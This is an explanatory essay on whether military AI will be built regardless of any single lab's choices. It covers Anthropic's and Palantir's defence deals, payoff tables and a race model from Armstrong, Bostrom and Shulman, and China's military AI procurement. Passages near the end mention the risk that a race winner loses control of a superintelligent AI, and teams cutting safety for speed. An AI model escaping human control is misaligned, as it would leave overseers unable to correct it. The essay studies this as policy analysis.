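# Military AI in rival states, and whether it will be built whatever any single lab does

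## What is being claimed when military AI is called inevitable?

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces or on their behalf. It includes chatbots that draft supply paperwork, software that sorts satellite images, programs that recommend targets to an officer, and weapons that select and attack targets on their own. China, Russia, Israel and the United States all have military AI programmes. Much of the technology comes from civilian companies. In the United States, some now comes from frontier labs such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which train some of the most capable AI models available.

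People inside and outside those labs disagree about whether the labs should do military work. A common argument is that the major military powers will have AI whatever any one company does. If one lab turns the Pentagon down, a competitor will take the contract or the government will build a model itself, and China will carry on regardless. On this view, a single company achieves little by refusing military work and does little harm by accepting it.

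Alexander Karp, chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis and targeting software to armed forces, made the claim about rivals in a *New York Times* essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*. Karp (2023) wrote that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about technology with military uses. He acknowledged in the essay that Palantir has a stake in the matter. The company repeated the phrase in a 22-point manifesto in April 2026. The manifesto had drawn 32 million views, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

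With its steps written out, the whole argument looks like this:

1. The militaries of China, Russia, Israel and the United States will go on pursuing AI whatever any single civilian developer decides.
2. If one developer withholds its technology, someone else will supply a substitute.
3. The substitute will arrive about as soon, work about as well, and carry about the same limits on use.
4. Therefore one developer's refusal or cooperation changes little.
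5. A developer does no serious wrong by contributing to something that would happen in much the same way without it.
6. Therefore a developer may take part.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims that evidence can support or undermine. Premise 5 is a moral principle, which a person can reject while accepting that refusal changes little. Speakers seldom state premise 3, although the argument fails without it.

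Karp accepts the first premise and seems to reject the fourth line. In the 2023 essay, he complains of engineers who will not work on military software and warns that rivals will punish American hesitation. That complaint makes sense only if the engineers' refusal hampers the military. In a statement to a US Senate forum on AI, Karp also wrote that America should seize a first-mover advantage "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries", so his case does not depend on what rivals do. Chatham House's *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment* (2023) objects that Karp left out Robert Oppenheimer's fear that the atomic bomb would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. If that fear applies to AI, what rivals build depends partly on what America builds, and the first premise is less fixed than it looks.

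### Existence, timing and terms

"They will have it anyway" can mean that a military will have useful AI of some kind without a given company's help. It can also mean that the military will have AI as good, and as soon, as it would have had with that help. Or it can mean that the military will use the AI under the same limits. The second and third claims can be true only if the first is, but the first can be true without them. Either of them can also be true without the other.

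The easiest claim to support is that military AI exists. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* describes a system that lets Beijing bring civilian AI firms directly into the modernisation of its armed forces, and cites work with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in military healthcare.

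The claim that military AI will be built leaves open when it will arrive and how good it will be. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Washington summit that America's allies cannot match its scale, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). Those allies will have military AI, but on Stanley's account it will not be as good. Delivery can also be slow even when the supplier is willing. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived nearly nine months later, on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

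Claude never reached the portal because of a dispute over terms. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any purpose it considered lawful. The portal worked without Claude, so the existence claim held, but that does not settle whether the military ended up with the same limits on use. Such limits seem to have been negotiable, since Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all signed contracts with the Pentagon, each with some restrictions. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats such restrictions as a real constraint on the buyer, warning that a commercial vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what a military is able to decide in practice.

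Some invented cases show that the timing, capability and terms of military AI can vary independently. A rival company might step in within a week with an equally capable model and a looser contract. A slower rival might sign an identical contract a year later. A government that lost its best supplier might build a weaker model of its own, two years late, and answer to no outside company about its use. In all three cases the military "has AI anyway", but the first company's decision still affected what it got, when, or on what terms.

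### "No single lab can stop it" and "nobody can stop it"

A second confusion is between what one lab can stop alone and what several can stop together. ABC News (2026) reported in June on a blog post about slowing AI development in general. According to the post, one lab could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a joint halt. A meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The post described this as possible in principle, citing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow gave up a class of missiles. It also noted that AI is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that earlier verification regimes took decades to build.

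A person can therefore think that one lab has almost no power over whether military AI gets built, but that governments have a great deal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes roughly this position. It argues that diplomatic agreements between adversaries have reduced catastrophic risks before, though current arms control is unprepared for frontier models. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This objection applies to stopping alone, but not to an agreement under which rivals stop together.

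The stronger claim, that nobody can stop military AI, may also be partly self-fulfilling. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American officials and AI firms invoke a race with China to argue against regulation at home, and contends that the same story reduces international efforts to toothless statements of principle. If that is right, some of the evidence that restraint is impossible exists because people say it is.

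### Which kinds of military AI need a frontier lab

Premise 2, about substitutes, is far more plausible for some kinds of military AI than for others.

Office and logistics tools are the most ordinary kind of military AI. According to Vincent, ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, supports unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. These tools need a capable general-purpose language model, but seldom the best one. A single lab's refusal matters least here, because several companies sell such models and anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public.

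Decision-support systems sort data and recommend actions, such as targets, to a human who decides. They do not inherently need a frontier lab. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme of this kind, began as a way to turn huge volumes of sensor data into intelligence, and early decision-support systems were narrow computer-vision tools, which recognise objects in images. No large language model was involved when Google left Maven in 2018. The systems have since expanded into data integration, targeting support and planning, and now include language models. Pakistan Today's *US says Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that a US government legal filing described the use of Grok through Maven in those strikes. Stanley put the scale at more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, with the system's support. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses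 Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes xAI telling a court in October 2026 that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations". The company had a reason to stress Grok's importance, since it was asking the court to pause a lawsuit over gas turbines at its data centres. Neither statement establishes how much worse Maven would have worked with another model, or with none.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, depend least on frontier models. A drone that must keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link cannot use a large model in a distant data centre, so it needs compact onboard software to steer and recognise objects. Ukraine's army developed autonomous attack drones in 2024 to defeat Russian jamming. A frontier model might help engineers write the software or help a commander direct many drones at once, but a military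 can still build the weapon if a lab withholds its model.

Cyber tools are nearly the opposite case. States hacked one another long before language models existed, so they do not need a frontier lab to attack a network. A stronger model adds speed and volume. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses drones, command and control, and cyber offence as separate military priorities, and notes that AI systems able to outpace human hackers in speed and cost could greatly expand a military's capacity for attack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out attacks previously associated with elite state-backed groups. When the newest model can do things that last year's could not, access to it is valuable, and a substitute that arrives six months later does not fully replace it.

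### What a partnership can consist of

"Working with the military" covers arrangements that give a company very different amounts of control. Under a research grant, a defence body pays a company or university to study a problem, and the results may end up in systems the researchers never see. Under a prototype agreement, the military pays for trial versions of something it might later buy. Anthropic announced one with the Department of Defense in July 2025, under which the department could spend up to $200 million.

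A cloud licence gives military staff access to a model that runs on approved servers, as Gemini does on GenAI.mil. The supplier can write usage restrictions into the contract, update the model, or stop providing it. When access goes through a contractor, the lab supplies the model and a firm such as Palantir builds it into software that the military already uses. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) gives the commercial reason for this arrangement: firms that have already mastered the complex rules of public contracts have a head start. The lab gains quick entry, but has a contractor between it and the people who use its model.

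An open-weight release gives up nearly all control. Nonzero's *AI Surrenders to the Military-Industrial Complex* recounts that Meta said in November 2024 that its Llama models were available to American national security agencies and their contractors, after reports that researchers linked to China's military were already using Llama. Once the parameters are public, a company can refuse to help a particular army but can no longer keep the model from it. A joint company is at the other extreme. The developer co-owns the business with a defence body or contractor, so it has a say in decisions and a share of profits, and gives up both if it leaves.

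### The argument over Claude and Palantir in 2024

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies would get the Claude 3 and 3.5 models through Palantir's AI platform, on servers from Amazon Web Services. The platform had Impact Level 6 accreditation, so it could hold data classified up to "secret". The announcement listed uses such as processing large volumes of data, finding patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials make time-sensitive decisions. More than a year later The Information reported that Palantir's customers had used the models to find patterns in classified data.

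To some observers the deal looked out of character for a company whose founders had left OpenAI over safety. Nonzero pointed to an essay from the previous month in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and use it to achieve military superiority. Amodei assumes that the lead matters and that companies can help secure it, which is the opposite of arguing that "it makes no difference".

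The sharpest public exchange took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *evhub's Shortform*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that the views were personal but that Anthropic had seen the post beforehand. Hubinger thought the partnership was good, arguing that anyone who takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously has to engage with the US government, and that trying to block it from using AI was "not a viable strategy". Hubinger said some uses would need very careful thought, but intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine". Hubinger also worried that trying to prevent every possible government misuse would make AI safety lose sight of catastrophic risks.

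An anonymous commenter made the replaceability argument: without Anthropic, the government would be far more likely to build its own language models on the computing clusters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, than to go without them. Opponents, this person wrote, imagine that it would have none. Tao Lin, replying to Hubinger, probably agreed that the partnership was good but doubted that blocking the government was hopeless. Lin argued that bureaucracy stops many military projects and that established contractors might win exclusive deals that delayed military AI by two years or more.

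The NSA forecast is about whether the systems will exist and Lin's is about when, so both could be right. What was known then about government AI favours Lin on timing. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) objected to a proposal that Washington build its own AI, from chips to applications, and argued that such papers tend to misunderstand an industry in which six months is a very long time. In separate notes, *government's role in AI*, Lockwood judged that industry led government in research, infrastructure and attracting people. A two-year delay from November 2024 would have lasted beyond the 2026 strikes on Iran, so it would have mattered. But Anthropic could not have caused it alone, because the nearest substitutes turned out to be the other frontier labs, not the NSA or a slow contractor, and the model named in the court filings on Iran is xAI's.

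Another anonymous commenter accepted that the NSA might build a model and thought this was arguably better. The commenter's reasons were that the agency would not sell to countries like Saudi Arabia and could more easily stop staff from leaving or spreading knowledge and code. The commenter added that most people in San Francisco already think working for the NSA is morally grey at best, and that Anthropic would not be telling everyone the work was morally acceptable. The commenter fully accepts the existence claim but still sees a difference between suppliers.

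Other replies were about trust. One commenter noted that the announcement did not limit Claude to intelligence analysis. Another Anthropic employee checked internally and answered that the contract allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis and kept the bans on weapons design and use, disinformation, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. An anonymous critic replied that American agencies had broken surveillance law before, and that if Anthropic's staff could not inspect classified use, nobody had good reason to expect the agencies to follow the contract. The critic proposed letting a few employees check how agencies used the models. A different commenter expected the company to permit weapons work once it became profitable enough. The concern about inspecting classified use is stronger than the prediction about profit, because it applies even if the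 company is sincere about its policy.

The broadest objection was about moral inhibition. An anonymous commenter warned that the deal would make people in San Francisco less reluctant to build such tools, and that the city would eventually ship the best surveillance technology to dictators. The commenter gave no evidence that one contract has this effect, which would be hard to measure. But the substitution argument leaves out this kind of harm, because a competitor can replace a lab's software without replacing the example the lab sets. Stephen Fowler, another participant, thought Hubinger's explanation "overly convenient" for someone whose job depended on it, and asked what future event would lead Hubinger to call the partnership a mistake.

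## Why would a state pursue military AI whatever others do?

The first premise is that states will pursue military AI whatever any single developer decides. Its defenders usually appeal to fear of rivals, arguing that no government wants to be without a weapon that its enemy has. But even for a government that fears its rivals, building military AI is the best choice only under some conditions. Governments also want military AI for reasons that have little to do with rivals, and those reasons may support the premise better.

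### The security dilemma

Fear can drive states to arm through what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose State A buys software that finds targets quickly, and means to use it only if State B attacks. B can see the software but not A's intention, and the same software would help A strike first, so B buys its own. A takes B's purchase as proof that it was right to worry and buys more, and both states have then spent money without becoming safer.

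It is harder for a state to judge a rival's strength in AI than in tanks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same programmes and disagree about who is ahead.

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thinks the security dilemma most accurately describes competition over military AI. Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, cites poison gas as a precedent. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much. With AI, Scharre worries about speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy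 defense secretary, asked how America would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made worse decisions than humans but made them faster. An army that would rather keep humans in charge might automate to keep up.

None of this yet makes building inevitable. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, notes that making a rival less secure may help a state by deterring an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response. Glaser argues that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm too, but that in other situations a state does better with restraint or arms control.

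### Two payoff tables

Game theory can distinguish those situations. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to build a military AI system or refrain. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with higher numbers being better. The numbers are invented.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

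In a prisoner's dilemma, rival states A and B each choose whether to build military AI, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2, when both would have got 3 if neither had built. Trust does not help, because a state that is certain its rival will refrain still gains by building.

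The second table swaps two of the values. Refraining together is now worth 4 to each state, and building alone is worth 3.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does, whether that is refraining or building. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but any of them may run off after a hare. It has two stable outcomes, both states refraining or both building, and which one occurs depends on how much each trusts the other to refrain. If A thinks B will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 1 + 3*p* to A on average and building is worth 2 + *p*, so refraining is better whenever *p* is above one half.

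Two changes could turn the first table into the second. A state gains less from building alone if its rival can copy the system within months, or if the system is unreliable. Both states gain more from refraining together if a war fought at machine speed would be hard for either side to stop.

Under the first table, it is inevitable that both states build, at least when they choose only once. Under the second, both may still build, but only because each expects the other to. One state with the first table's preferences is enough to make both build. If A ranks the outcomes as in the first table and B as in the second, A builds, and B then builds too because 2 is better than 1.

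Even with the payoffs in the first table, the case for inevitability is weaker if the states face the choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, can detect cheating, and each threaten to build forever once the other builds. A state that cheats gains one point this year (4 instead of 3) but loses one point in every later year (2 instead of 3). Restraint is then the better choice for any state that values a point next year at more than half a point this year. So the strict version of the premise holds only if the payoffs match the first table and either detection is poor or governments are short-sighted.

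The United States and China could both be building military AI in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so their building doesn't show which one they are in. Their behavior when they have good reason to believe the other has held back is a better test, because a state keeps building in a prisoner's dilemma but slows down in a stag hunt. Attitudes to inspection are also informative, since reassurance alone can be enough in a stag hunt but has to come with a threat of punishment in a prisoner's dilemma. The history of arms control includes some tests of both kinds.

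How much a lead is worth also helps show which table fits better. In an October 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that a gap of six to twelve months between American and Chinese labs "means nothing" if the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier in using AI. The second table would then be closer to the two countries' situation, because building first would gain little. But Scharre was speaking before the Pentagon put Gemini on GenAI.mil, and a lead of a few months is worth more the faster a military adopts new models.

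### Motives that need no rival

Some benefits of military AI would remain even if every rival gave it up. Let *b* be the value of those benefits to any state that builds, which is added to the payoffs for building in the second table. Building alone is then worth 3 + *b*, against 4 for refraining together. If *b* is greater than 1, building is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If *b* is greater than 2, both states are better off if both build than if neither does, so they have no reason to sign a treaty.

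Saving soldiers' lives is the most sympathetic of these motives. Much military work is dangerous even without an enemy. Scharre's 2021 article reports that more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents made up nearly 32% of all deaths in the forces. A photograph in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) shows a small drone that inspects miles of fuel systems, which keeps people away from leaks. Such a drone is worth buying whether or not a rival has one. However, weapons built to save soldiers' lives may not do so. Richard Gatling hoped his rapid-fire gun would spare soldiers by letting smaller armies do the same work, but machine guns went on to kill enormous numbers of them.

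A shortage of officers or recruits can also give a state reason to pursue military AI, even if its enemy has none. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that governments of fragile states worn down by long wars may use AI to replace people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. They call this plausible but dependent on context, and note that the risk could shrink or even reverse if AI supports human staff instead of replacing them.

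Saving money is a motive for rich and poor states alike. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that Ukraine had largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars, while the warships they sank or damaged were worth hundreds of millions. This is better evidence for the value of cheap uncrewed craft than for the value of AI. But a navy that sees those figures will want such boats whether or not its rivals have them, and software that can steer them without a radio link makes them more useful.

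Some governments also want AI for control at home. Scharre described checkpoints in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has imprisoned many Uyghurs, with biometric scanners and cameras that read licence plates. Kitchen knives there carry QR codes so the authorities can trace them. Scharre estimated that Tiananmen Square had about 200 cameras, and thought their main purpose was to stop protests before they start. This is more police work than military work, but the two overlap, because a state that pays for software to follow people through a city is also paying for skills and data that an army can use to recognise objects from the air.

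These motives are strongest for logistics, inspection, surveillance and cheap drones, and much weaker for systems meant mainly to react faster than an enemy's machines. A state without rivals might well buy inspection drones, but it would have little reason to hand firing decisions to software because humans are too slow. The premise is therefore best supported for the most ordinary kinds of military AI, while for the most dangerous kinds it depends most on the payoff tables.

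### The Pentagon's race argument

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out an official race argument in its memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* of 9 January 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the American military to become an "AI-first" force and describes the transformation as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

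The memorandum sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Others cover simulation, deterrence and office work, and the GenAI.mil portal is meant to reach three million military and civilian staff.

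Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Contracts for AI services must include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, the kind of term the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over. New systems must have parts that outsiders can replace "at commercial velocity" without the main contractor's help. With this last requirement, the Pentagon is trying to make its suppliers replaceable, which would reduce the effect of one lab's refusal. How easily it can swap one model for another depends partly on such requirements.

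The unclassified text names no rival country and gives no evidence about what any rival is building. Hegseth says that America already leads, and sets no condition for slowing down. Speeding up while ahead is what the first payoff table predicts, but a state that had large benefits of its own, or that distrusted its rivals, would do the same. The memorandum is therefore good evidence of what Washington intends, but weaker evidence that it has no alternative. The memorandum also attributes the race to "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", which makes the private sector as a whole a cause of the competition, even if no single company is indispensable to it.

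The armed services have since used the same language. In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* promised a "decisive decision advantage over near-peer adversaries", and the U.S. Navy later adopted a plan for an "AI-first" fleet.

### How much safety racers give up

Hegseth also writes in his memorandum that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". Alignment means that an AI system does what its designers and users intend. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off between speed and safety.

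In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

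In the version where no team knows any capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected loss from the added risk of disaster is *ε*/*n*, because each of the *n* teams is equally likely to win. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

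With *μ* and *e* both set at 1, the formulas for this version and for two others give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more information usually make disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the relative importance of capability (*μ*) at 4, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. When *e* and *μ* are both low, teams can also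 be safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own.

Enmity has a large effect. In the two-team case without information, halving *e* reduces the risk from 50% to zero.

Knowing more about a rival makes restraint possible in the stag hunt because a state can learn that its rival is holding back. But nobody can hold back in the race model, so a team learns only how close the others are. Inspectors who reported a rival's progress without securing any promise to stop could therefore make both sides less careful.

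The model assumes that every team races, so it cannot show that racing is inevitable. In the version without information, the risk falls from 80% to 75% if one of five teams withdraws, which shows that one participant matters. That figure does not apply directly to a lab that turns down the Pentagon, since the lab usually keeps competing in the commercial market. The model also assumes a single winner and a single decisive technology, which fits superintelligence better than targeting software that dozens of armies can own at once.

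### Is it an arms race?

The phrase "AI arms race" came partly from opponents of autonomous weapons. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers who opposed them warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with such weapons. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes such declarations as political rhetoric, which people use both to demand more spending and to appeal for measures that reduce risk.

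Scharre's objection is about definitions. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. Scharre contrasted this with an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In the 2025 interview Scharre put the share at about 1% and said that this was "not even a priority". Scharre preferred to call it an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use AI well.

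The argument has a gap because Wallace's test concerns growth, while 0.7% is a share, and a small budget can grow very fast. According to figures in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. But Wallace was measuring whole military budgets, and fast growth in an item worth less than 1% of the total barely changes that total. Figures as different as $800 million and $5 billion for neighbouring years also show how little agreement there is on what counts as AI spending.

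The budget request for 2027 is further evidence against Scharre's case. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that had received $225.9 million in 2026. Much of this 240-fold increase is relabelling. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure combines all the department's spending on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance. A fairer comparison is the total request for drones and counter-drone technology, which ExecutiveGov put at more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level.

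Even that comparison covers aircraft, boats and interceptors as well as AI. The money was also uncertain when the Pentagon asked for it. Breaking Defense reported that most of the autonomy group's funding depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. If Congress granted the request in full, American spending growth would be well above Wallace's threshold. An arms race in Wallace's sense also requires a rival's budget to grow similarly, and the rivalry to cause both increases.

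The "race" label matters less to the inevitability argument than the dispute over it suggests. Scharre rejects the label but still thinks that militaries will keep adopting AI and that none of the major powers supports a ban on autonomous weapons. He worries that talk of a race encourages militaries to skip tests. Schedule pressure can have the same effect without a race. It led the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

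### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim have traced how technology companies and officials used talk of a race with China to win contracts and resist regulation. An article in Transformer that draws on their research recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, which would match humans at most mental tasks. Altman wanted billions in government funding to keep pace, and one official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

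The researchers also doubt that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need. There is a little evidence that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that America's declared race for "global dominance" had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

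This evidence is strong on motive and on China's AGI policy, but it doesn't settle the question about military AI. A company can profit from a claim that is true, and a government with no plan for AGI may still want drones, targeting software and cyber tools, as China's military procurement suggests. Jake Sullivan, US National Security Advisor from 2021 to 2025, gives the best-known reply from the other side. In an interview republished by 80,000 Hours, he called competition a "chronic condition" of relations with China that no grand bargain can end, and argued for competing hard while keeping guardrails against war. This concedes a lot to the critics, because guardrails are worth negotiating only if rivals' choices can change.

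### The dangers of racing, and demand from smaller wars

Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see three dangers if the United States starts such a race. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, because automation leaves less time for decisions in a crisis and because a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to attack early. And whoever wins might lose control of the AI. They acknowledge that war may be less likely because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because both countries have nuclear weapons. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker.

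If their third danger is real, building first is worth less than the race argument assumes, which moves the great powers from the first payoff table towards the second. But restraint could still fail even if it is in both countries' interest, because AI is hard to count, and a government that cannot tell whether its rival is refraining will find it hard to put *p* above one half.

Even if Washington and Beijing reached a settlement, other governments would still buy military AI. Kempkey and colleagues study wars that do not pit great powers against each other, such as civil wars and proxy wars. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. These wars create demand for military AI among governments that are not racing to build superintelligence, and they let suppliers test systems in combat. Kempkey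 and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up competition by showing everyone what works. They estimate the direction of this effect but not its size, and warn that much depends on how quickly advanced AI reaches weaker states, a process that open-weight models speed up.

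## What has China's military sought, and how far does it depend on American technology?

American officials and companies who argue for developing military AI quickly usually name China as the rival. Part of their argument can be checked because China's military publicly advertises for much of the AI it wants to buy. Researchers in Washington have collected thousands of these advertisements, along with contract award notices and papers by Chinese military scientists. These documents are good evidence of what the military wants, but weaker evidence of what it has. They also contain many references to American technology.

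### "Intelligentized" warfare and military-civil fusion

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, divides its modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation brought in modern vehicles and heavy equipment. "Informatization" connected them through networks and data. "Intelligentization", the current aim, adds AI to analyse the data and speed up decisions. The PLA expects to win by paralysing an enemy's sensors, communications and command posts, so it needs to find those weak points quickly. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) traces the doctrine to a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University, which made intelligentized warfare the main model of future conflict.

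Xi Jinping repeated the goal on 30 July 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He gave no date for completing it, although in the same speech he urged the PLA to meet its general modernisation goals for 2027.

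China's traditional defence companies have struggled to develop this technology, so the PLA also looks to civilian suppliers through military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced its present form in 2007, and Xi made it central to defence planning. Chinese officials now use the phrase less often in public, but the aim seems to have survived. According to Xinhua's longer Chinese report on the July session, Xi called an "integrated national strategic system" the necessary path to military modernisation, and McFaul and colleagues identify such a system as the goal of military-civil fusion.

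### What the military asked for

The largest public study of the PLA's requests is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and an OpenAI model to find these in a larger set of procurement documents and translate them, then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese.

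Many requests were for decision-support systems. One PLA office wanted software to predict the course of political events from news and other public data. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. For targeting, the military mostly sought help finding, identifying and tracking things, such as submarines in sonar recordings or camouflaged soldiers in images. It also asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, and for a deepfake system with a library of source material in at least ten languages.

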